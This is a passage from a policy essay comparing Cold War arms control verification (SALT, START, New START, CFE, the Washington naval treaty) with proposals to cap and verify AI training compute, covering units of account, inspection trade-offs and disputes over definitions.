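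**Chip-hours.** *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the hours each type of chip spends on each piece of work. The companies would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publish their conversion ratios. They would also estimate how much capacity sat idle, including spare chips and racks not yet in use.

Chip-hours are easy to log, but the amount of computation done in each hour varies. At half of peak speed in an 8-bit format, an H100 would need about 278,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations. At a quarter of peak speed, it would need twice as many. A ceiling on chip-hours would therefore reward engineers who keep their chips busier. Dean and Larsen mainly want to limit a share of the hours. In their example, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. Applying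 such a limit requires someone to classify the work first. It also doesn't cap total compute, so a company that tripled its chips could do almost as much of this research as before.

**Chips owned.** The conversion into H100-equivalents matters most for this measure, and it depends on numerical precision. Chips can work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but they lose some accuracy. A new chip might be twice as fast as an H100 when both use 8-bit numbers, and four times as fast when the new chip uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 still uses 8-bit ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. An owner could keep eight of the new chips unmonitored if inspectors compared them at 8 bits, but only four if inspectors used the 4-bit speed.

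American export rules from 2022 and 2023 adjusted for numerical precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counted half as much as a 16-bit one. This is a counting rule, like counting each bomber as ten warheads. The export rule would be fair if two 8-bit operations contributed as much to training as one 16-bit operation, but too lenient if developers learned to train equally well with 8 bits.

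Precision has the opposite effect under a ceiling on operations per run. If every operation counts as one regardless of precision, a developer limited by the ceiling has a reason to choose 16-bit arithmetic to get the most out of each operation, whereas a developer short of chips would choose 8-bit arithmetic to get more operations. Counting chips by arithmetic speed also leaves out their memory and the links between them, so manufacturers would have a reason to improve both.

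**Power capacity.** Inspectors could count megawatts without converting between chip types. Scher and colleagues list power monitoring as a way to find chips, but they don't use power as their unit. A power ceiling would reward efficiency, because a data centre could double its training without drawing more power if a new generation of chips did twice as many operations per unit of energy. Inspectors also couldn't tell training from serving customers, or an AI data centre from an ordinary one, without going inside.

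Two more invented countries show how much a comparison can depend on which of these units is used. C has 100,000 H100s, each drawing 0.7 kilowatts. D has 40,000 of the imaginary new chips, each drawing one kilowatt. Both train for 100 days with 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, but C divides its chips equally among ten models and D trains only one.

| Unit | C | D | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
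| Operations in the largest run | 8.6 × 10^25 | 6.9 × 10^26 | D |
| Operations in all runs | 8.6 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 | C |
| Chip-hours, without conversion | 240 million | 96 million | C |
| H100-equivalents, by 8-bit speed | 100,000 | 80,000 | C |
| H100-equivalents, by each chip's fastest format | 100,000 | 160,000 | D |
| Power for the chips, in megawatts | 70 | 40 | C |

Someone worried about a single very capable model would consider D the more dangerous country, but D ranks first in only two of the six rows. A ceiling of 2 × 10^26 operations per run would stop D's project without affecting C. If the ceiling were instead 90,000 H100-equivalents, compared at 8 bits, only C would have to give up chips. Each government would probably argue for the unit that constrained the other, as the American delegates did over fuel in 1921. Applying both ceilings would constrain both countries, much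 as START I limited missiles, warheads and throw-weight at the same time.

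## Matching the limit to what can be checked

A unit of account is of little use if the other side can't count it. During the Cold War each superpower checked on the other mainly by national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, radars and other sensors operated from outside the other's territory. A satellite can photograph a silo during months of construction or a submarine at its pier, but it can't show a missile in a warehouse, the number of warheads under a nose cone or the work of a design team.

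The naval powers had relied on outside observation too. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new one from spies or the press. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the Washington and London treaties therefore needed no inspections. The Admiralty knew that small excesses of tonnage would escape notice, but judged that they would matter little. Japan's overweight cruisers were such violations. The same governments reached no agreement on aircraft, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and only inspectors inside it would know.

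### Launchers, seen from orbit

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check it. The Soviet Union rejected the inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors themselves. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I a few years later. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Satellites could count launchers reliably but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

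Article V of the Interim Agreement protected this kind of monitoring by barring each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using deliberate concealment to impede them. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation stated for the record that it considered the article particularly important where submarines were being fitted out or berthed.

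The agreement also used silo size as a rough guide to missile size. A larger missile generally needs a larger silo, so the two sides agreed not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. This left some doubt about how much a silo's volume could grow. Widening a silo by 15 percent adds 32 percent to its volume, but making it 15 percent deeper as well brings the total increase to 52 percent. SALT II settled the matter by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent.

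Mobile launchers were harder to check, since they can move at night and hide. The United States wanted to ban them in 1972 but dropped the demand to get an agreement, and the freeze covered only fixed launchers. Counting launchers works as long as a missile without a launcher is of little use. SALT II allowed one missile per launcher in the areas around the silos and banned systems for rapid reloading, but it left a gap by setting no ceiling on spare missiles stored elsewhere.

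### Making the invisible countable

SALT II set a separate ceiling of 1,200 on launchers for missiles with MIRVs, so each side had to know which of the other's missiles had them. Three Soviet types of land-based missile had flown both with one warhead and with several. The American negotiators argued that nobody could tell which version was in a given silo, so each side should assume it was the one with several warheads. The Congressional Research Service (1982) calls the resulting rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" and reports that the Soviet Union accepted it after long American urging.

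The rule has two steps, in the text from the American Presidency Project:

1. A missile type counts as MIRVed if any missile of that type has flown with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, even if other test flights carried only one.
2. A launcher type counts as MIRVed if any launcher of that type has held or fired such a missile. Every launcher of the type then counts, apart from those used for testing and training.

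Radars could observe flight tests and satellites could identify launcher types, so neither side had to open a missile, though this method led to some overcounting. The treaty also counts every long-range missile launcher around two Soviet bases, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed, so the Americans did not have to tell them apart. If launchers are converted later, the MIRVed and other versions must look different from outside.

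The treaty applied a similar rule to aircraft. An aeroplane of a heavy bomber type could be left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months after the treaty entered into force to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such features. The treaty required only an externally visible difference, of any kind, between existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles and those without them.

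SALT II's rules on test data were weaker. A missile under test radios measurements, called telemetry, to the ground, and the other side intercepts them. SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification of the treaty. It didn't define when encryption impeded verification, so a state accused of hiding something could reply that the data had no bearing on the treaty. START I later banned most encryption of telemetry and required the two sides to exchange recordings of it.

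Critics also thought some of the limits were finer than the instruments could measure. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* reports that American estimates of Soviet missile volumes were uncertain by about 10 percent, and asks how anyone could check a limit of 5 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the treaty applies the 5 percent separately to a missile's length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight, and a missile 5 percent longer and wider has about 16 percent more volume. But weight rises roughly in proportion to volume, so the objection holds for the limit on launch-weight.

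SALT II also had the two sides exchange numbers. When they signed, the Soviet Union declared 608 land-based launchers for MIRVed missiles and the United States declared 550. The two governments were to update these figures at regular meetings of a joint commission. A declaration is a cooperative measure, a step one state takes to help another check on it. It proves little alone, but it gives the other side a specific number to compare with its photographs.

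### Looking under the nose cone

The MIRV rule determines whether a launcher counts as MIRVed, not how many warheads its missile carries at a given time. Under START I, inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type. Satellites could not have verified New START's count of the re-entry vehicles actually aboard.

START I allowed routine inspections, short-notice visits to suspect sites and a permanent watch at certain missile plants (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). At those plants, foreign inspectors stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle or container big enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. New START dropped the permanent watch. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because the watch was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

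New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile for the hosts to open and counted the objects inside. The hosts could cover the objects to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all.

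If a country must declare how many warheads are on each missile, inspecting a small sample can deter cheating, because a single wrong number is evidence of a false declaration. Suppose the country secretly adds warheads to a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors open one missile at random on each of ten visits. They have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one overloaded missile, and an 88 percent chance after twenty visits. Without a declaration for each missile, the inspectors would learn only what was on the ones they opened.

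Baker finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of START I, New START and the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. That is encouraging, though these systems had at most a few known attempts at serious violation to catch. Inspections were also easy to stop. Those under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia formally halted them in August 2022. The following February, it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the ceilings. Satellites could still count silos, but the United States had lost its best check on warheads. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that the treaty's expiry ended the last binding transparency arrangement for the two countries' strategic forces.

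### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Even if inspection works well, states seldom accept it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an inspector who can see whether a state is cheating can usually see other things too, such as where its defences are weak. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, state B may arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. A deal without inspections is possible only if

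δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and A can use it to reward B for complying. λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and A notices success at once. If the effort hasn't succeeded yet, A detects it with probability τ. On the right side, G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future.

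As an invented example, let λ be 0.1, S be 10 and k be 1, and ignore the discount. If G is 30, A needs only an 11 percent chance of detecting an unfinished effort, which spies and satellites might provide. If G is 80, A needs a 67 percent chance and probably has to send inspectors. But as B opens up, A learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, and at some point A would gain more by using that information than by keeping the deal. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter B without revealing so much that it tempts A to break the deal, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

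Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programmes, but the same office also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime, and that the United States mistook this for evidence of hidden weapons.

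The INF negotiations ended better. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The banned SS-20 missile also looked much like the permitted SS-25, which came out of the same factory. American engineers designed a factory-gate sensor that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's technical details. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected.

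Scholars such as Nancy Gallagher put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are an obstacle only because the trade-off stops the other side from offering enough access to satisfy them. Their own INF evidence makes this reply less convincing, because the Soviet leadership also changed its mind about the danger of inspection after deciding that its generals opposed it largely to hide their own incompetence. How severe the trade-off looks therefore depends partly on who is judging it. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in a later book, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

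### Daley's three warnings

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this work to AI. He imagines an American-Chinese agreement under which each side must declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement would provide warning but would not limit capability. He thinks it is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected this would have little reason to notify its rival.

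He warns that evidence of compliance also contains secrets. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. These could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

Better monitoring instruments may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying (2021)* argues that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage. Daley adds that AI could extract information from data that look harmless, for example by inferring a laboratory's schedule from a series of brief compliance reports. A government that hands over records today also has to consider what a rival's future systems might extract from them.

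His last warning is that how much checking is enough is a political decision, made within limits set by the technology. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither side got its number from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Daley mainly argues that these problems feed one another. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. The INF sensor suggests that negotiators can sometimes break this cycle by limiting inspection to one narrow measurement. Daley wants something similar for compute, with monitoring whose output the inspected state can audit. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks,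 but regards its use against a hostile state as conjecture. Baker was more hopeful in 2023, expecting that privacy-preserving chip inspection, once developed, would reduce secrecy concerns to a level that states had accepted for nuclear weapons.

### Which parts of compute resemble silos

| Possible object of a limit | Visible from outside | Needs cooperation to check | Nearest weapons counterpart |
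|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply | Number and type of chips inside | Silo |
| Chip shipments | Output of a few large factories, trade records | Where each chip goes after its first sale | Missiles leaving a monitored plant |
| Small cluster | Very little | Declarations and visits | Mobile launcher |
| Size of a training run | Rough upper bound from power and time | Records of what the chips ran | Warheads under a nose cone |
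| Training method | Very little | Code and access to researchers | Weapons research |

The most cautious proposals set limits far below what outsiders can easily see. About 400 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within a month. They would draw 280 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to distinguish their site from ordinary buildings. The draft's monitoring begins at 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts. If outsiders could reliably find only sites whose chips draw at least 100 megawatts, a site just below that threshold could hold nearly 143,000 H100s and complete a run of about 10^27 FLOP in three months, a thousand times the draft's limit. The SALT negotiators accepted a limit that measured the danger poorly because they could check it from outside. Scher and colleagues based their limit on the danger, so their treaty would need inspectors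 from the start.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI, a general-purpose capability in which the rivalry is over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a limit on AI as such, but a weaker one to a limit on chips or factories, which inspectors can count. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, include restrictions on computing hardware among the ways a state might verify limits on military AI, alongside intrusive inspection and rules about a system's visible features.

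A compute treaty could borrow the MIRV rule and assume that every cluster does the largest training run it can. A cluster of 13,000 H100s would then count as one run of 10^26 FLOP every three months, whatever its owner did with it. Inspectors would have to count chips but wouldn't have to check what the chips were running. The overcounting would be a much bigger problem than it was in 1979, because a company that used its chips only to serve customers would still use up its country's allowance. A counterpart to the bomber rule might reduce the overcounting by exempting chips built without the fast connections that large training runs normally need. The exemption would be safe only as long as developers couldn't train well over slow connections.

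Training runs also differ from silos in timing. A silo took months to build and stayed where it was, so even a late photograph was useful. A developer can copy a finished model within hours, and Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after that is too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants checks during training, which require access to the chips when the developer has the most to hide.

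## Deciding what falls inside a category

Two governments can both see a weapon clearly and still disagree about whether it counts under a treaty. In 1970, American intelligence spotted a prototype of the Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, and negotiators were still arguing about it in 1979. Such disputes usually began because negotiators had left a word vague or had set a cutoff very close to the characteristics of a weapon one side already had.

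### A light missile that grew

The SALT I Interim Agreement barred both countries from converting launchers for light land-based missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it didn't define "light" or "heavy". In the statements attached to the *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972), the American delegation regrets that the Soviet side would not agree on a definition and says the United States would treat any missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service.

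That missile was the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of about 69 cubic metres. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was replacing it with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study hostile to the Soviet record, reports that Washington had told Moscow it would set the limit at 70 cubic metres.

The Soviet Union replied that it had never accepted the American definition. The binding text limited the silo, not the missile, and American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos by more than the permitted 10 to 15 percent. American officials had assumed that nobody could fit a much larger missile into an SS-11 silo. In 1978 the State Department told the Senate that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. Even Colin Gray, a defence analyst and critic quoted by the Heritage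 Foundation, wrote that the Soviet Union was violating only a unilateral American understanding.

SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light missile in service when the two sides signed, which by then was the SS-19. This gave the United States a clear threshold, but one well above what it had asked for in 1972.

### A bomber that could just reach America

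The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) listed the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as existing heavy bombers, but not the Backfire. It also covered any future type that could perform a heavy bomber's mission in a "similar or superior" manner, and left the criteria for those types to a joint commission.

*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a case study by an American air force colonel, covers the argument within Washington as well as the one between the two governments. American agencies agreed that the Backfire had a marginal ability to reach the United States without refuelling, if it flew high on a one-way mission and landed in a third country. They disagreed about how marginal that ability was, with the CIA estimating a substantially shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency.

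The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count the Backfire bomber based on its capabilities. The Soviet Union said it was a medium bomber for use around the edges of Soviet territory, and the deployments supported this, since about half the aircraft went to naval aviation. A rule based on capability would also have been awkward for the United States, because American aircraft in Europe could reach the Soviet Union and Moscow had wanted to count them since 1969. American officials didn't want to discuss refuelling either, because their bombers depended on a large tanker fleet.

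The United States wavered on whether to count Backfire. In November 1974 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, told reporters that it would not count, but he soon allowed the delegation to propose counting it. In January 1976 he offered to exempt the 120 aircraft already built and count the rest. When the Soviet Union refused, he offered a limit of 275 Backfires until 1982, and the Soviet Union refused that too. Counting Backfire would have forced it to retire other weapons to stay under the ceiling of 2,400, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had given his personal word that Backfire was not a heavy bomber.

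The two sides settled the matter outside the treaty. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give Backfire the ability to strike the United States, including by refuelling it in flight, and would not raise the rate of production. The statement omitted the rate. When Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 a year, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer, but Brezhnev confirmed the figure the next day. By August the White House was saying that any significant upgrade in range or payload would be inconsistent with the statement, and Moscow was replying that American interpretations did not bind it.

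At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires outside the treaty's ceiling before SALT II's term ended in 1985. That is more than the 156 heavy bombers it declared under the treaty. Still, the United States had obtained a limit on an aircraft that the treaty left out, and it kept the right to build a comparable one. Croker predicted that Washington would find it very hard to reverse the concession later, and he was right. START I also left Backfire out, and Moscow again limited the aircraft in a separate declaration, this time to 300 plus another 200 in the navy.

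### An old missile or a new one

SALT II let each country test and deploy one new type of light land-based missile. A missile was new if it differed from every type tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in size, launch-weight or throw-weight. The Soviet Union used its allowance on the SS-24. In 1983 it was also testing a mobile missile, the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The official Soviet names, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, fitted this description.

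The Reagan administration charged that the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type because its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by far more than 5 percent. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. That figure was open to question because most of the SS-13's tests took place in the 1960s, when American data on them were limited.

The administration also argued, without relying on the baseline, that if the SS-25 really was an old type, it broke a different rule. For certain missiles of existing types with one warhead, SALT II required the re-entry vehicle to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a country could not leave room for more warheads. Soviet encryption of the test data made both charges harder to settle.

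The governments never agreed, and President Reagan cited the SS-25 in May 1986 when he announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits. The data that accompanied START I in 1991 supported the US position, with a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. START I measured throw-weight somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of two-thirds.

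### The same hull, altered

The CFE Treaty counted an armoured personnel carrier toward its ceiling if the vehicle was designed and equipped to carry a combat infantry squad. Armies also build command posts, radar carriers and ambulances on the same hulls. The treaty called such a vehicle a "look-alike" and did not count it if it had no gun of 20 millimetres or more and could not carry a squad.

The hardest case was the Soviet MT-LB, a tracked vehicle that towed artillery but had space for infantry in the back. Classifying it by purpose would have exempted thousands of possible troop carriers, but classifying it by capability would have used up the allowance on tractors. The negotiators counted the ordinary version and exempted those in which mechanics had removed the squad's seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the wall and floor at six or more points. A mechanic could cut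 the welds, but an inspector who looked inside would notice. In 1991 the Soviet Union relabelled whole army units as naval, and the United States later accused Russia of wrongly designating some personnel carriers as ambulances.

New START had a similar problem with American conversions. The treaty capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, and a country could remove one from the count by making it incapable of its nuclear role. The United States altered 56 missile tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers. In February 2018 it declared exactly 800. Russia said it could not confirm that the alterations had worked and complained that American crews could reverse them. It also objected that the United States had excluded four silos by calling them training silos, a category the treaty did not contain. Counting those 101 items would have brought the American total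 to 901.

American officials answered that the treaty let the converting country choose its method and did not require the change to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors had seen the results. The two sides disagreed about how much work it should take to make a converted weapon usable again. Interwar navies had faced a similar problem with light cruisers built with room for heavier guns. The dispute was still unresolved when New START expired in 2026.

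Some of Russia's new weapons fitted none of New START's categories. President Vladimir Putin announced several in 2018, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The treaty counted ballistic missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers, so Russia treated both weapons as outside it. A party could raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in the treaty's joint commission, but the other side could still deploy it in the meantime. Avangard, a manoeuvring glider, was easier to classify because it flew on a ballistic missile that the treaty counted. Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019.

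### What settled the arguments

The simplest way to settle an ambiguous case was to name it. SALT II did this for the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to a bomber that counted toward the limits. An agreed statement exempted these aircraft "in their current configuration", so the Soviet Union could not put bombs in them and still claim the exemption. Another statement dealt with the SS-20, a medium-range missile that shared its first two stages with the intercontinental SS-16. The Soviet Union agreed not to test or deploy the SS-16, or even to produce its third stage, which would have turned an SS-20 into an SS-16.

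Lists and agreed statements work well for weapons that exist when the negotiators meet, but they don't help with later ones such as Poseidon. A general definition can cover later weapons, though the parties then have to agree on whether it applies to each one. At an exhibition, inspectors can examine an alteration directly, but they can't establish how quickly a crew could undo it. Unilateral statements were the weakest remedy. The American definition of a heavy missile gave Washington grounds to complain in 1975 but no means of stopping the SS-19.

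Standing commissions handled questions that came up after signing. SALT I set up the Standing Consultative Commission, and START I, the CFE Treaty and New START each had a counterpart. By 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation, Soviet officials admitted in the commission that they were late in dismantling 41 of them, before the Americans could raise the issue. The Soviets accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished.

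The commission also discussed roughly 150 new Soviet silos that American satellites had detected in 1973. They had the blast-away doors and suspension equipment of missile silos, but Moscow said they were launch-control centres. In 1977, after further talks and another look at the intelligence, the United States accepted that the Soviet Union was "then" using them as launch-control centres, which leaves room for a later change of use.

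Based on this record, the Senate Intelligence Committee expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity in SALT II as far as it could, but still considered the commission a valuable forum. The commission's successes involved facts and deadlines under a rule that both sides accepted. It had much less basis for settling the SS-19 question, because the two governments had never agreed on a rule. A commission also needs both parties to attend, and the New START commission last met in October 2021.

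### What belongs to a training run

A ceiling on compute per training run requires a definition of a run, but developers build a model through several separate computations. They test ideas on small models and abandon some large runs. They may use an older model to write synthetic data (artificial training examples) or use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. After the main run, they fine-tune the model on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour what succeeded.

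Take an invented project under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, the figure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 5 × 10^23 |
| Writing synthetic data with an older model | 3 × 10^23 |
| Main training run | 7 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempting tasks | 3 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: adjusting the model | 1 × 10^23 |

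The main run alone is within the limit. Adding fine-tuning and the adjustments made in reinforcement learning brings the total to 8.1 × 10^23, still within the limit. Counting the model's attempts at tasks as well brings it to 1.11 × 10^24, which breaks the limit. Everything in the table comes to 1.91 × 10^24. A developer could reasonably argue that a model attempting a task is only being used, not trained, much as Moscow argued that the Backfire was only a medium bomber.

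Existing laws differ on which compute counts toward a model's training total. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European Union's AI Act counts activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before release, such as generating synthetic data. The EU definition is broader, but it depends on intention, which an inspector can't determine by examining a chip.

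Failed experiments are difficult to handle whether or not a treaty counts them. An abandoned run adds nothing directly to the finished model, though it may have taught the developer how to train that model. If the treaty excludes such runs, a developer can do most of its research without using any of its compute limit. If the treaty includes them, someone has to decide which of several later models each run counts toward.

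Distillation raises a similar problem about whether to count an earlier model's compute. Suppose a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model before the treaty and now trains a small one on its answers. Counting the old model's compute toward the new one would forbid every such copy, however weak, while ignoring it would let a small run produce a model with abilities that took far more compute to create. A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 used a cost test instead, covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

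Scher and colleagues rely less on the definition because their agreement also restricts research that would advance frontier AI. An experiment could therefore violate the agreement even if it used very little compute. But somebody must then decide which research advances frontier AI, and that decision is open to dispute too.

### Sorting a company's work

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal mostly avoids the question of where a run begins and ends by classifying everything a company does with its chips as either capabilities work or something else. Capabilities work means any computing that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes generating and filtering data, training, experiments (successful or not), and running models internally for any of these purposes.

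The log of chip-hours lists the owner, code and datasets for each research job. For a model in use, the company records the volume of text and whether the output is used in training. AI systems and human reviewers then classify the jobs, and the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify.

The record of what feeds into training matters because some of the compute used to serve customers can also count as capabilities work. In the example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. It trains on some of the output it produces for customers, so the compute behind that output, 2 of the 19 points, counts as capabilities work. This brings the capabilities total to 66 percent.

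Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt a definition and accept that it will misclassify some work. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, though they ignore activities that use little compute. SALT II's counting rule similarly favored overcounting, since it treated every launcher of a MIRVed type as MIRVed.

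Counting all of a company's work would be simpler still. Westover and Sheffield keep some exemptions because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety research, narrow product development or both if reviewers found the boundary too hard to apply.

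Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that a company could get around the rule by labeling capabilities work as something else or by using external compute that its disclosure leaves out. Neither method requires an outright lie. A research team under pressure to meet a target might describe a borderline experiment as safety work and believe it. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives.

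One safeguard is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category was mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent was mislabelled, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise that a project was mislabelled from a description the company wrote.

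Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even then, though they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan. In their post about the plan, they discuss limiting capabilities work to 15 percent of compute. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the limit allows. If the error is 6 percent of the reported amount, the true figure would be only about 16 percent.

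Companies might prefer a rule that avoids classifying research, such as a delay before they use a new model internally. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing the delay would need nearly the same audit. A company could obey the delay on the chips it reports and run the new model on unreported chips, so the auditor would still need an account of all the compute.

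## Setting the level: equal ceilings or a frozen gap

Once governments agree on what to count, they have to decide how much each may keep. They can freeze their current levels, which preserves the gap between them, or set one ceiling for all, which makes the larger force shrink. The Washington Treaty mixed the two methods by holding Japan near its existing strength and giving Britain and the United States the same ceiling.

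### Stopping in 1921

Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the three largest navies build no capital ships for ten years, and he named the ships each should scrap. The proposal, printed in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, called for the United States to give up all 15 capital ships it was building, on which it had spent more than $330 million.

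| | To scrap or cancel, as proposed (tons) | To keep, as proposed (tons) | Share given up | Given up under the treaty (tons) | Final ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 500,650 | 63% | 771,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,000 | 604,450 | 49% | 591,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 299,700 | 60% | 415,000 | 315,000 |

Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) lists the tonnages given up, and a newspaper report in Papers Past lists the fleets that would have remained. The percentages count unfinished ships at full tonnage and exclude eight Japanese ships that existed only as plans. Britain gave up the smallest share because most of its fleet was already afloat. Dividing the final ceilings by 105,000 gives the ratio 5:5:3.

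In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from that November, Hughes denied having chosen a ratio for Japan. He wrote that his experts had simply measured existing strength, including the completed part of ships under construction. This made the ratio "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", so he considered 10:6 generous. He argued that letting each country claim a fleet to suit its national needs would return them to competitive building.

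Hughes's measurement was less neutral than he made it sound. The tonnages in his proposal put Japan at 53 percent of American strength if older ships marked for scrapping are left out and unfinished ships are counted in full. Counting all finished ships and no unfinished ones puts Japan at 63 percent. Adding the battleship Mutsu, which Hughes classed as unfinished but Japan said had already joined its navy, raises that to 68 percent.

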